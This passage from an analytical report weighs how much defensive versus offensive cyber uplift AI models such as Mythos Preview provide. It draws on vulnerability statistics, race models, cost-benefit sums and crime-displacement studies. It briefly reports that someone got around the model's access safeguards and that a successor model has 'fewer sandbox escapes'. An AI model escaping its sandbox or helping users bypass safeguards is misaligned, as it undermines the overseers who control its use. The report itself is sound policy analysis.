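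It is less clear how much of the increase came from Mythos Preview. In simple averages with no comparison group, published flaws per firm rose from 29 a month to about 116. The firms' own teams were recorded as finding about 28 of the additional 86, an eightfold rise in their monthly total. People outside the firms found another 36, and it isn't recorded who found the rest. Most of those outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, so early access can't directly explain their contribution. They may have been using public models, which were also improving. Mosk treats the internal finds as the most direct evidence that the model helped, and they are much stronger evidence than the total.

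Mosk tested whether having more flaws to fix slowed firms down, using flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerabilities from researchers, had reported to vendors. The firms with Mythos Preview fixed these no more slowly than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also kept up, taking a median of one day to ship a fix.

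Both tests leave out flaws that remain secret and unfixed, and there may be many of these. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had identified over 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by late May. The 13 firms in the study were publishing only about 470 more flaws a month than before. The figures cover different groups, and some of the flaws were in online services that don't publish them, but a large backlog of unfixed flaws could exist without showing up in Mosk's data. He acknowledges this, and that he can't see whether users installed the fixes.

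Outside researchers responded by moving to other vendors' code rather than leaving the field. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the 13 firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected based on researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many as expected in the code of other vendors outside China. Vendors without Mythos Preview therefore got more help from people who didn't have it either, a benefit that a test of the model would miss.

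The benefit was small in absolute terms. The drop averages about one flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had concentrated on these firms, and some of it may continue a decline that began before the launch. The 13 firms didn't run short of outside help, because newcomers more than made up for the researchers who moved.

### Fewer attacks, or just more flaws?

Mosk found that the share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. That share was only 1.4% to begin with. The share exploited within three months showed a similar fall relative to the 26 other firms. But the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch.

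A simple example shows why the first result says so little about the second. If firms publish 300 flaws a month and attackers exploit six, the share is 2%. If the firms then publish 600 and attackers still exploit six, the share is 1%. At least three explanations fit these figures:

- Attackers would never have used the 300 extra flaws, so fixing them averted nothing.
- Attackers would have found and used six of the extra flaws over the next two years, so fixing them averted attacks that nobody could have observed yet.
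- Attackers were becoming more capable and would have exploited 12 flaws this month, so the defenders' work has already averted six.

The larger denominator can show that the extra flaws were less likely to be attacked than the usual ones. An assessor who applied the old 2% rate to each extra flaw would claim six averted attacks without evidence. The figures can also show that publishing more flaws did not lead to a large number of new attacks, which was a real danger. But attacks were averted only if fewer flaws were exploited than would otherwise have been.

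Mosk compares the 13 firms with 26 others to estimate what would have happened without early access, but there is too little data to be conclusive. The best estimate is that the number of flaws exploited within three months fell by about a third relative to the 26 firms. The statistical uncertainty ranges from a 68% fall to a 38% rise, and the estimate relies on flaws published in only two months after the launch. A change in zero-days is even harder to detect because the 13 firms have only about four a month. Even if early access had halved that rate, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing six or more in two months.

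The comparison with Chinese firms covers more months, but the first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product appears a median of 175 days after the flaw is published. For the 13 firms, it usually appears by the day of publication. As a result, few attacks on Chinese products are on record within one month of publication, or even three.

The share of zero-days would also fall almost automatically as models find more flaws. Companies often learn about a zero-day because somebody is already attacking with it, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code has usually not been used, so adding many such flaws lowers the share. Mosk accepts this explanation and calls the decline suggestive, so his conclusion that defenders got there before attackers describes the flaws better than the attacks. In a separate count, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming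 Findings* (2026) similarly finds that attackers had exploited two of 442 cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic.

There is still reason to think the extra flaws were worth fixing. A standard forecasting system, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, rated them just as dangerous as earlier ones. Relative to the 26 firms, the number of flaws with public exploit code also grew by about two thirds, in line with disclosures. Attackers apparently had more opportunities than they could use. If a shortage of skilled labor limited them, a model as good as the defenders' could remove that limit and make flaws that looked harmless in 2026 valuable to them.

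### What a head start is worth

If defenders have a model to themselves, they can remove flaws before attackers are able to look for them. A small model of this race assumes that both sides will eventually have the same AI system. Attackers who have it find and use any given flaw at a rate u, and defenders who have it find the flaw, fix it and get the fix installed at a rate v. If defenders start T months early, the share of flaws that attackers reach first is

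e^(−vT) × u/(u + v)

The first factor is the share of flaws left after the defenders' head start, and the second is the attackers' chance of reaching each remaining flaw first. If attackers start early instead, the same reasoning gives 1 − e^(−uT) × v/(u + v). The results below assume that both rates are 10% a month.

| Length of head start | Attackers reach first, if defenders start early | Attackers reach first, if attackers start early |
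|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 37% | 63% |
| 6 months | 27% | 73% |
| 12 months | 15% | 85% |
| 24 months | 5% | 95% |

The two sides' measured uplift is the same in every row, so the result of symmetric crediting would also be the same. But when one side gets access six months before the other, the attackers' share is either 27% or 73%, depending on which side is first.

A head start helps defenders much less if they can't fix flaws and install the fixes quickly. If they do this at only 2% a month, attackers reach 83% of flaws first when defenders have no head start and 74% when they have a six-month one. The head start then lowers the attackers' share by 9 percentage points instead of 23. A long list of unfixed flaws would also be valuable to anyone who stole it.

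The model leaves out the tools attackers already have and keep using during the head start. It also covers only flaws that exist when the race begins. Flaws in code written later start a new race, in which the earlier lead doesn't help.

### How long a head start lasts

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said at the launch that the world should prepare for such capabilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months" (Wired, quoted in The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*). Later tests suggest that the lower end of his range is possible. Mosk cites an estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that two leading Chinese open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between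 August and November 2026.

The open model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which ran from first reconnaissance to full control. In an AISI test of the same length, Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and Mythos Preview three times. If the tests are comparable, Kimi K3 roughly matched Opus 4.6 about five months after that model's release but still trailed Mythos Preview.

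The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models did so in about 20. An attacker with an open model might therefore be close behind in moving through a poorly defended network but much further behind in writing new exploits, a difference that a single figure for the length of the head start would hide.

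Other people may find the same flaws with other tools. By November, Anthropic had marked about 1,670 of the findings in its public record as duplicates, up from two in early September. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity takes this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Duplicates are only about 4% of the total, and the jump may partly reflect the timing of updates, since Anthropic updates the record in large batches. But if others can find these flaws within months, some attackers probably can too.

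Restrictions on access can also fail suddenly. In June 2026, reportedly after someone found a way around the safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to get a license before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut the models off for everybody. Two weeks later the government exempted some trusted partners. Defenders who depended on the models lost part of their head start, while attackers who used other models were unaffected. The National Academies conclude that controlled access may buy time but is unlikely to last when the technology spreads so quickly.

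Defenders could extend their lead by getting each new model first. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released a successor in November that it says is better at finding vulnerabilities. If a newer model finds everything an older one can, defenders who use it promptly could stay ahead even after attackers get something equal to Mythos Preview. But they would have to search for and fix vulnerabilities again with every new model, which would be hard for the maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down.

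How much credit a model deserves for helping defenders therefore depends partly on other developers' plans. Defenders lose their head start once attackers can use a good enough model from any developer. If a rival will release an equally capable open model in three months, a developer that restricts its own model for a year gives defenders only a three-month head start. Releasing a model to everyone on the same day doesn't guarantee that attackers and defenders will adopt it at the same time. If attackers start using it that week and a hospital needs six months to approve it, the hospital faces the 73% in the table, however well the model performed in defensive tests.

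## Defenders without the money or staff to use AI

Getting a model before attackers do doesn't help an organization that never uses it. Many schools, clinics and small businesses have nobody whose main job is security, so they may benefit little from better defensive tools, but attackers with better tools still put them at risk.

### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, who had run IT security for the Texas Education Agency, coined the term "security poverty line" in 2011. In Cisco's *Breaking the cycle of security poverty* (2023), she defines it as the line below which an organization "cannot be effectively protected". Organizations below it lack some mix of money, expertise, capability and influence.

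Money pays for tools and staff, and expertise is knowing which tools to buy and how to run them. Capability is being able to make a change at all. Nather gives the example of an organization that can't put security controls on its network because it doesn't run the network itself. Influence is the power to make other people change what they do. According to Sophos, a security company, these people include an organization's own executives, suppliers and partners.

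AI may help with some of these defenders' problems much more than others. For example, a clinic might book appointments with an outside company's software. An AI model might find a flaw in the software cheaply and explain it in plain language, which partly makes up for the clinic's lack of money and expertise. But the clinic can't rewrite the supplier's code, and the supplier may ignore such a small customer. The model's success would still count as defensive uplift in a test of how well it finds flaws, even if the flaw were never fixed.

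*Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) counts more than small organizations as below the line. It includes local governments, large companies with low profit margins, and fields such as aviation and healthcare, where safety is a far greater concern than security. It cites a 2019 survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized British firms placed themselves below the line, and a 2017 estimate of up to 75% for the healthcare industry. Both figures are old, and it isn't clear where the line is. Security experts who named the minimum set of tools listed anywhere from four to 31, according to an account of one of Nather's talks by Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities.

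### When a small victim becomes worth attacking

Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, write about "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, understaff security and struggle to follow standard practices such as prompt patching. They argue that most of these organizations have escaped serious harm because attacking them didn't pay. A criminal makes a profit on average only if

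pV > c + f

where p is the chance that the attack succeeds, V is what a success earns, c is the cost of the attempt and f is the expected cost of getting caught.

Suppose a dental practice would pay a £2,000 ransom, and an attack on it has a 20% chance of working. The attack is worth £400 on average, so a criminal whose time costs £1,000 will leave the practice alone. If an AI-run attempt costs £65, as the NCSC estimated for its simulated company network, the criminal makes £335 on average, even though the practice's security hasn't changed. For a criminal with the same odds and no fear of arrest, the smallest ransom worth pursuing falls from £5,000 to £325.

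Murphy and Stone expect AI to change the other terms too. AI can coach people who couldn't have carried out an attack before. It may also lower f, because investigators often identify attackers by their reused tools and working hours, and an AI agent can write new tools and work around the clock. However, an attacker who uses a commercial AI service leaves a different trail, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign found. Criminals also have to negotiate the ransom and launder the money. If that used up £1,800 of the £2,000 ransom, the attack would bring in only £40 on average and still wouldn't be profitable.

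The contest models are also limited in what they can show about organizations without the money or staff to use AI. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result about equal boosts applies when both sides increase their effort. If the attacker doubles its search and the defender does nothing new, the attacker ends up with twice as many zero-days, regardless of the defender's existing coverage. Murphy and Stone conclude that whether AI favors offense or defense matters little for organizations that barely invest in defense.

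An organization with money may still fail to fix its security problems. The credit agency Equifax had a security executive, an IT department and regular audits. Years before Chinese state hackers stole records on about 148 million Americans in 2017, an audit found eight deficiencies in how the company managed patches. The auditors recommended automated patching and an accurate inventory of its systems, but Equifax had done neither when the hackers broke in through a forgotten application. AI might have found that application, but Equifax had already failed to act on similar advice.

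### What British businesses do

Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 British government survey as evidence. Only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login), and 19% had trained any staff in security over the past year. In the newer edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) from Britain's technology department (DSIT), the figures were 34%, 47% and 19%. Two-factor authentication has become more common, but the other two figures have barely changed.

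The overall figures mostly describe very small firms, because most businesses are very small. The differences by size are large:

| Share of businesses | 1–9 employees | 10–49 | 50–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained staff in security in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% |
| Have a formal security policy | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Review risks from immediate suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
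| Have an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% |
| Noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% |

Only 31% of British businesses were using, adopting or considering AI for any purpose. The World Economic Forum found that 77% of organizations were using AI in security, so the two surveys probably covered very different organizations. Some of the British firms may also have AI in their email filters without knowing it.

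The last row of the table fits poorly with Murphy and Stone's argument. If attackers had begun to find small firms worth attacking, those firms should be having more trouble. The share of all businesses that noticed a breach or attack was 43%, the same as the year before and down from 50% the year before that. The share reporting ransomware fell from 3% to 1%.

Some of this may reflect differences in what firms notice, because a shop with no monitoring can miss an intrusion that a bank would catch. DSIT's researchers also finished their interviews in December 2025, before the release of Mythos Preview and other 2026 models. The figures are good evidence that AI had not caused a surge in attacks on British businesses by then, but they can't show whether one has begun since.

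### Why an average misleads

If AI cuts breaches by 90% at one in five equally exposed organizations and does nothing for the rest, total breaches fall by 0.2 × 90%, or 18%. If AI also lets attackers double their output, total breaches rise to 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 times their original number.

When attacks double, breaches still fall by 80% at organizations able to use the tool, because it cuts the share of attacks that succeed by 90%. Breaches double at all other organizations. An assessor who tested the tool only on organizations able to use it would miss this increase and expect the tool to easily outweigh the doubling of attacks.

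In general, if s is the share of breaches that would have happened at organizations that benefit, r is the reduction there, and m is the factor by which attacks grow, the total changes by a factor of

m(1 − sr)

When attacks double, sr must reach 50% just to keep the total where it was. No improvement in the tool can achieve this if only a fifth of organizations benefit. A perfect tool would still leave breaches 60% higher. A tool half as good that reached everyone would leave them only 10% higher, because it would prevent 45% of breaches everywhere. (These figures assume that attackers don't also turn from the protected fifth to the others, which would make matters worse.)

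Breaches are not equally harmful, though. If s stands for a share of harm instead of a share of breaches, the same formula gives very different answers for the same tool:

| Share of harm at organizations that benefit | Change in harm if attacks stay the same | Change in harm if attacks double |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.5% | +91% |
| 20% | −18% | +64% |
| 50% | −45% | +10% |
| 80% | −72% | −44% |

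The fifth of defenders that benefits could belong in any of these rows. If it includes the banks, cloud companies and software makers that everyone else relies on, the last row may be closest, and the many small firms left out would matter less than one would expect from their number. If most hospitals and water systems are left out, one of the first two rows is more likely. Lohn notes that state, local, tribal and territorial governments manage much of the critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its systems are too varied and numerous to defend well. Herr and colleagues place some of these governments below the poverty line.

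A supplier's size is also a poor guide to how much harm a breach there can do. Herr and colleagues describe how attackers broke into a small heating and air-conditioning contractor and from there reached the cash registers of Target, a large American retailer, compromising millions of customers' card details. Cisco describes a car manufacturer that had to shut down a whole plant because of a possible breach at a small parts maker. An assessor who recorded only the harm at the contractor would find it trivial, while recording the harm at Target would make it look as if a well-defended company had failed. It is more useful to estimate how much harm better protection at the contractor would have prevented.

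Estimates of the harm to small firms vary widely. Herr and colleagues cite findings that an attack costs a small or medium-sized firm $200,000 on average and that 60% of victims close within six months. In DSIT's survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the most expensive 5% started at £4,000. These figures must describe different kinds of event. DSIT counts phishing emails that did no damage, while the larger figures probably come from serious attacks. DSIT also warns that its survey is too small to measure rare, very expensive incidents well, and these may account for much of the total harm.

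### Who pays for a breach

Even a firm that can afford enough protection may buy too little if it doesn't have to compensate other people harmed by a breach. Economists call this uncompensated harm an externality. According to Jisc, Nather compares insecurity to pollution for this reason.

Suppose a breach would cost a firm £100,000 and its customers £400,000. The firm has a 10% chance of a breach each year, and an AI tool costing £15,000 a year would reduce that to 4%. The tool would prevent £30,000 of expected harm a year, twice its price, but only £6,000 of that harm would fall on the firm, so the firm turns it down. It would also turn down a perfect tool at the same price, since removing all its risk would save it only £10,000 a year. At £5,000 a year, it would buy even the imperfect tool.

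More attacks can eventually persuade the firm to buy the tool, but its customers face greater losses before then. If the chance of a breach doubles to 20% and the tool still prevents 60% of breaches, it would save the firm an expected £12,000 a year, which still isn't enough for the firm to buy it. Its customers' expected loss meanwhile rises from £40,000 to £80,000 a year. Murphy and Stone note that firms tend to spend more on security only after an attack. If many do so at once, there won't be enough specialists to hire, and replacing old systems can take years even when firms have the money.

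The harm from a cyberattack can spread widely. WannaCry, a self-spreading attack in 2017 that locked files and demanded payment, earned its makers about $250,000 but caused over $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. In 2021, a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline led to panic buying of gasoline across the American South. After its breach, Equifax had to pay at least $380 million to compensate users, less than $3 for each person whose records the hackers took.

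Murphy and Stone would set a legal minimum standard for security and let people sue companies that lose their data through negligence. This would make companies bear more of the cost of those losses, though Murphy and Stone expect it to influence large companies more than small ones. A business with £50,000 in assets can't pay £400,000 in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent harm on that scale. For businesses like this, Murphy and Stone propose government-subsidized security audits, and Nather suggests subsidized basic security services.

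### Protection through large vendors

The main counterargument is that small organizations don't have to defend themselves alone. Schneier on Security's *All Those Companies that Can't Afford Dedicated Security* made this argument in 2013. A company that uses Gmail for email, an outside firm for payroll and an online service for customer records has hardly any computer systems of its own to secure. The providers secure those services, and a provider that improves its defenses with AI protects all its customers at once.

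DSIT's figures give this reply some support. Among British businesses, 81% have up-to-date malware protection and 74% back up their data to a cloud service, but 34% have the two-week update policy and 33% monitor what users do. Vendors often build in the more common measures or sell them ready-made, while the rarer ones usually require someone in the business to make a decision. This pattern is what one would expect if defaults caused the difference, though it doesn't prove that they did.

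Vendors could include more security by default. Jisc reports that Nather suggested customers press providers to include two-factor authentication in the basic product instead of selling it as an extra. Herr and colleagues want the large technology companies to offer the most secure versions of their products at no extra charge, at least to smaller firms. With either change, a small firm would no longer need to know which extra to buy.

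Cloud services leave some risks in place. A thief with an employee's password can log in to a well-defended service, and one reader of the 2013 post replied that a break-in at a dominant provider could affect a large part of the economy at once. Many organizations also have equipment that no cloud provider can run for them. After the Heartbleed flaw became public in 2014, owners of some industrial control systems waited weeks for the manufacturer to pass on the fix, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got one.

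### Shared specialists and cheaper advice

A small firm can also share a security specialist with other firms by hiring an outside provider. In Britain, 44% of the smallest businesses now do this, up from 39% a year earlier. AI could make it much cheaper by letting each specialist look after more clients. For example, a specialist who costs £80,000 a year would cost each client £4,000 if shared among 20 clients, but £800 if shared among 100.

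Providers may not want these clients. Venture in Security's *Lifting the world out of the cybersecurity poverty* explains that investors hesitate to fund companies that sell security to small businesses, because each sale is small and slow. A former vendor quoted in the 2013 post joked that 800 security companies were chasing the same 1,000 customers. Providers may still have to spend as much to find each client, even if AI lowers the cost of serving them.

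Still, businesses that already have IT providers can get AI through them. One small company's chief executive told DSIT's interviewers that the firm's IT provider "has the final say". Whether a firm like that uses AI depends on its provider, and one provider's decision can cover many clients.

Cheap AI may also help the least skilled people most, since experts already know much of what a chatbot could explain. Nather argues that automation can make up for missing expertise, especially where staff are junior. This is her opinion, and her employer at the time, Cisco, sells security products, but some defenders clearly need help. The owner of one very small business told DSIT's interviewers that they had asked their grandchildren for advice, but the grandchildren went "too deep". An AI assistant that had details of the owner's computers and explained things at the owner's pace could do better.

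If the unskilled gain most, the result of the earlier example reverses. Suppose AI cuts breaches by 20% at the skilled fifth of defenders and by 90% at the rest. Total breaches would fall by 76% if the number of attacks stayed the same, and to about half their old level if attacks doubled.

Security advice helps only if people act on it. DSIT found that 58% of British businesses recognized at least one piece of government security guidance, and 38% of those had changed something as a result, which is about 22% of all businesses. AI advice could be more specific and so more persuasive. But unskilled attackers can get the same kind of coaching, and they have already decided to attack, while a shop owner first has to think of asking about security.

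### Help that requires nothing from the defender

Some help reaches organizations that never think about security. A software maker can use AI to remove flaws before it sells a product, then send out fixes that install automatically. An email provider can block malicious messages, and a web host can filter out attacks on its customers' sites. Governments can break up criminal operations before they reach a victim. They can also pay for technology that makes widely used software safer. Murphy and Stone favor this approach partly because it doesn't depend on each vulnerable firm agreeing to take part.

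Two-factor authentication that is on by default requires only a little more, since each employee has to register a phone or other device. Free tools, training and subsidized audits require much more. Jisc's summary of Nather's talk notes that open-source software isn't really free, because organizations need skilled people to run it, and that a detailed dashboard may not much help a part-time administrator who just needs to fix a problem. An audit can also correctly identify problems that nobody then fixes, as happened at Equifax.

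An assessor can therefore give more credit for defensive uplift delivered through products people already use than for uplift each organization must obtain for itself. For the clinic with the flawed booking software, whether the supplier has and uses the model matters much more than whether the clinic does.

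## Attacks that move to less protected targets

When one organization improves its security, criminals who would have attacked it may attack another one instead. Criminologists call this displacement, a term that also covers changes of method, place and time. A gang that can no longer get into a bank's network might turn to a school, trick one of the bank's employees over the phone, attack a branch in another country, or wait for a holiday weekend when fewer people are on duty. In each case, some of the harm that the bank's defenses seemed to prevent still happens.

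### How much of the averted harm comes back

Allowing for displacement,

harm averted across society = harm averted at protected targets × (1 − d)

where d is now the share of that harm that reappears elsewhere. If a tool saves its users £10 million and d is 30%, society saves £7 million. If d is 1, the tool has only moved the harm.

The value of d depends on how many attacks move and who the new victims are. Suppose an attack on a bank costs £1 million, and 40% of the attacks that banks prevent move to hospitals, where each costs £4 million because of delayed treatment. Then d is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and saving the banks £10 million leaves society £6 million worse off. If protecting some targets makes others safer, d is negative.

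Criminals who want money will accept almost any victim who can pay, so they are the most likely to switch to a less protected target. Lohn distinguishes them from hacktivists, who act for a political or social cause, and from state hackers, who may break into a particular corporation to help their own country's companies. A spy who wants one manufacturer's engine designs gains nothing by breaking into an unrelated firm, but has good reason to try another method against the same manufacturer. An assessor should therefore count stolen designs rather than blocked emails, because a spy whose emails are blocked may still get in through a supplier.

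### Protection that attackers can and can't see

A thief who sees a lock on one steering wheel can take the next car. But thieves in the United States couldn't avoid cars with LoJack, because nothing on the outside showed which cars had it. LoJack is a small hidden radio transmitter that police activate after a theft to find the car. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) found that car theft fell sharply in central cities that had LoJack, while rates of other crimes barely changed.

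They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the research, reports that police recovered 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of all stolen cars, and that the arrest rate was three times as high as for cars without it. In Los Angeles the device led police to 53 workshops that dismantled stolen cars. LoJack owners received less than 10% of the total benefit, which means d was below −9.

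In Mexico, by contrast, the same device shifted some thefts to other states. From 2001, Ford installed LoJack in certain models in four states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) used insurers' records to compare thefts in each group of cars with earlier thefts in the same group. Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48%, or 119 a year. But in states without LoJack, thefts of the same Ford models rose by 22 a year, so d was about 18%. In the third of those states nearest to the LoJack states, the risk of theft for these models rose by 156%.

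An earlier draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (2008), explains the contrast with a rule for when stealing a car is worthwhile:

B(1 − P) − JP ≥ C

where B is what a workshop pays for the car, P is the chance of failure, J is the cost to the thief of going to jail, and C is the cost of the attempt. Say B is $1,000, J is $20,000 and C is $500, and that a thief fails 1% of the time with an ordinary car and 50% of the time with a LoJack car. If 4% of cars visibly have LoJack, the thief avoids them and steals from the other 96%. If the same 4% have it secretly, the chance of failure is about 3% for every car. The expected gain drops from $790 to $378, less than the cost of trying, and the thief leaves all the cars alone.

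This deterrence depends heavily on J. A hacker who is safe from arrest has a J close to zero, and the thief in the example would go back to stealing if J were that low.

Hidden protection can still deter such attackers by reducing what they earn. A ransomware gang can't easily tell from outside which companies have working backups and will refuse to pay. If an attack brings in £1,200 on average and costs £1,000, attacking any company becomes unprofitable once more than a sixth of the companies that used to pay can refuse. If AI cuts the cost to £65, about 95% of them have to refuse before attacks become unprofitable. Cheaper attacks therefore weaken the protection that well-prepared companies give to everyone else.

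Attackers can also easily see much of the protection used online. A server often reveals which version of a program it runs, and Lohn lists the ease of finding targets as an advantage for attackers. AI agents that test thousands of systems for a particular weakness would make even more protection visible, making online defense more like Ford's program in Mexico than LoJack in Boston.

### What reviews of crime prevention found

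The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary crime. Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results, including how often evaluators found displacement and how often they found the opposite, a benefit that spread beyond the protected targets.

| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Spreading benefit found |
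|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The last row, which is often cited, shows that displacement was the exception in the projects reviewed and that benefits spread just as often. But almost half of the examinations were about changes of place, where benefits spread most often. In the other 300, evaluators found displacement 28% of the time and spreading benefits 17% of the time. Changes of target and method matter most online, so the overall balance is too favorable to apply to cybersecurity.

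The 26% is how often evaluators noticed any displacement, however small, so it is also not an estimate of d. In the 13 studies with evidence on the amount, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the direct benefit. An earlier review of 33 studies found substantial displacement in only three. Both results suggest that d is usually below 1, though the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that evaluators may miss offenders who move to another jurisdiction or switch to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud.

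*Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* gives two reasons why protecting some targets can also reduce crime against others. Offenders don't know how far the new risk extends, and they overestimate how much the extra effort has reduced the rewards. On the Kirkholt housing estate in England, extra protection for some houses reduced burglaries across the whole estate. *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* found that the annual burglary rate in new homes fell from 1.1% to 0.8% after the Netherlands required them to have burglary-proof doors and windows. Burglars also seemed to avoid older homes right beside new ones, although the overall effect on older homes was unclear.

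The benefits of protection don't always spread, even to nearby targets. After a terrorist attack in Buenos Aires in 1994, police guarded every Jewish institution in the city around the clock. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car theft fell steeply where the guards stood but didn't change appreciably outside that narrow area. Thieves could see exactly where the protection ended. An attacker who can test a computer system for a few pounds can also find out how well it is protected, so the uncertainty that protected the unimproved houses in Kirkholt may not protect companies that haven't improved their defenses.

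### Payment cards after the chip

Card fraud is closer to cybercrime, because the criminals are organized, want money and can work remotely. Chips made payment cards much harder to copy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that in many countries fraud then shifted to payments made without the physical card, such as online purchases, and that the rate of such fraud rose significantly right after the switch to chips.

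Britain has had chip cards for about 20 years. Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone* reports that losses from counterfeit cards have fallen by 95% over that time. But criminals still steal large sums in other ways. Computer Weekly, citing UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, reports that losses from purchases with stolen card details rose by 3% last year to £423.5 million. Losses from scams in which victims approve the payment themselves rose by 19% to £576 million.

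Treating these sums as displaced counterfeit fraud would greatly overstate d. Much of this fraud would have happened even without chips, because people now buy far more online than they did 20 years ago. To estimate d, a researcher would need to know how much online fraud there would have been without chips.

The United States is a useful check because it adopted chips about a decade later. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) finds that online fraud on debit cards rose gradually over ten years, with no immediate surge. One possible reason is that American criminals had less need to move online. A companion briefing, *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025), finds that counterfeit fraud hadn't fallen on one of the two main types of debit network. It began to fall there only between 2021 and 2023, according to the Kansas City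 Fed (2026).

On those same networks, fraud with lost or stolen cards increased. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief who has the real one. Card issuers lost less to in-person fraud, while merchants and cardholders lost more. The overall rate of in-person fraud on these networks rose, but anyone who studied only the issuers would have judged the chip a success.

Comparable estimates for ransomware are hard to find. The recent fall in ransomware reports from British businesses could mean that gangs gave up, moved to other countries or concentrated on fewer and richer victims. A better test would look at what happens after one group's security suddenly improves. If an insurer started requiring all its clients to use two-factor authentication, for example, a researcher could check whether attacks rose among similar companies with other insurers, including companies abroad.

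### Why some attacks don't move, and what AI changes

Offenders who meet better protection move on only if they can find another target worth the trouble. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing explains partial displacement by offenders' motivation, their familiarity with other places and methods, and the opportunities nearby. A casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has installed better security. Someone who knows how to steal cars may not know how to commit fraud. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to keep looking for another target, and ransomware gangs fit both descriptions.

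Distance limits the displacement of street crime, but it hardly matters online. Which?, a British consumer group, reports that overseas companies processed 75% of fraudulent online card sales in 2024, and that scammers open merchant accounts in several markets and switch among them to avoid a ban. The low rates of displacement between neighborhoods are therefore weak evidence of how often cyberattacks move to other targets.

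The Mexican result probably applies better to cyberattacks, because thieves there kept stealing the same car models. Gonzalez-Navarro argues that they were supplying a market for particular parts. A hacker with an exploit for one company's firewall has a similar reason to look for others who use that firewall, in any country. Researchers studying displacement online should therefore look first at users of the same software, not at companies in the same city.

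AI weakens most of these limits, which raises d. It makes new targets easier to find and can supply skills that a gang lacks, so a group used to attacking office computers might learn to attack cloud services. It also makes poorer victims worth attacking, so a gang that loses its best targets is less likely to quit.

But AI also pushes d in the other direction, because attacks move only if attackers couldn't already attack everyone they wanted to. For example, 200 of 1,000 equally attractive companies might get a perfect defense, while gangs can move freely from one company to another.

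| Attacks the gangs can carry out per year | Attacks before the defense | Attacks after the defense | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 900 | 900 | 800 | 44% |
| 1,000 or more | 1,000 | 800 | 0% |

In the first row, the gangs are short of labor, so every attack the defense blocks frees them to attack another company. In the last row, the gangs were going to attack every company anyway, so protecting 200 doesn't make the other 800 worse off.

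Murphy and Stone argue that the world before AI was like the first row because attackers lacked trained people, not vulnerable companies. They cite research on the ransomware gang Conti, which had vacancies that required considerable knowledge and training. If they are right, the claim that better defense merely moves attacks was most plausible before AI and should become less plausible as AI replaces human labor. The world in the last row is still much worse, with 800 attacks a year instead of 100. An assessor should count that increase as offensive uplift, but should not also assume that every attack the defense blocks will move elsewhere.

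This depends on AI relieving whatever shortage limits the gangs. If AI can break into any company but people still have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money, a gang might be able to handle only 100 victims a year. It would then take almost no effort to replace any victim, and d would stay close to 100% until there were hardly any unprotected companies left. So evidence about how gangs collect their money may be as useful for estimating d as evidence about how they break in.

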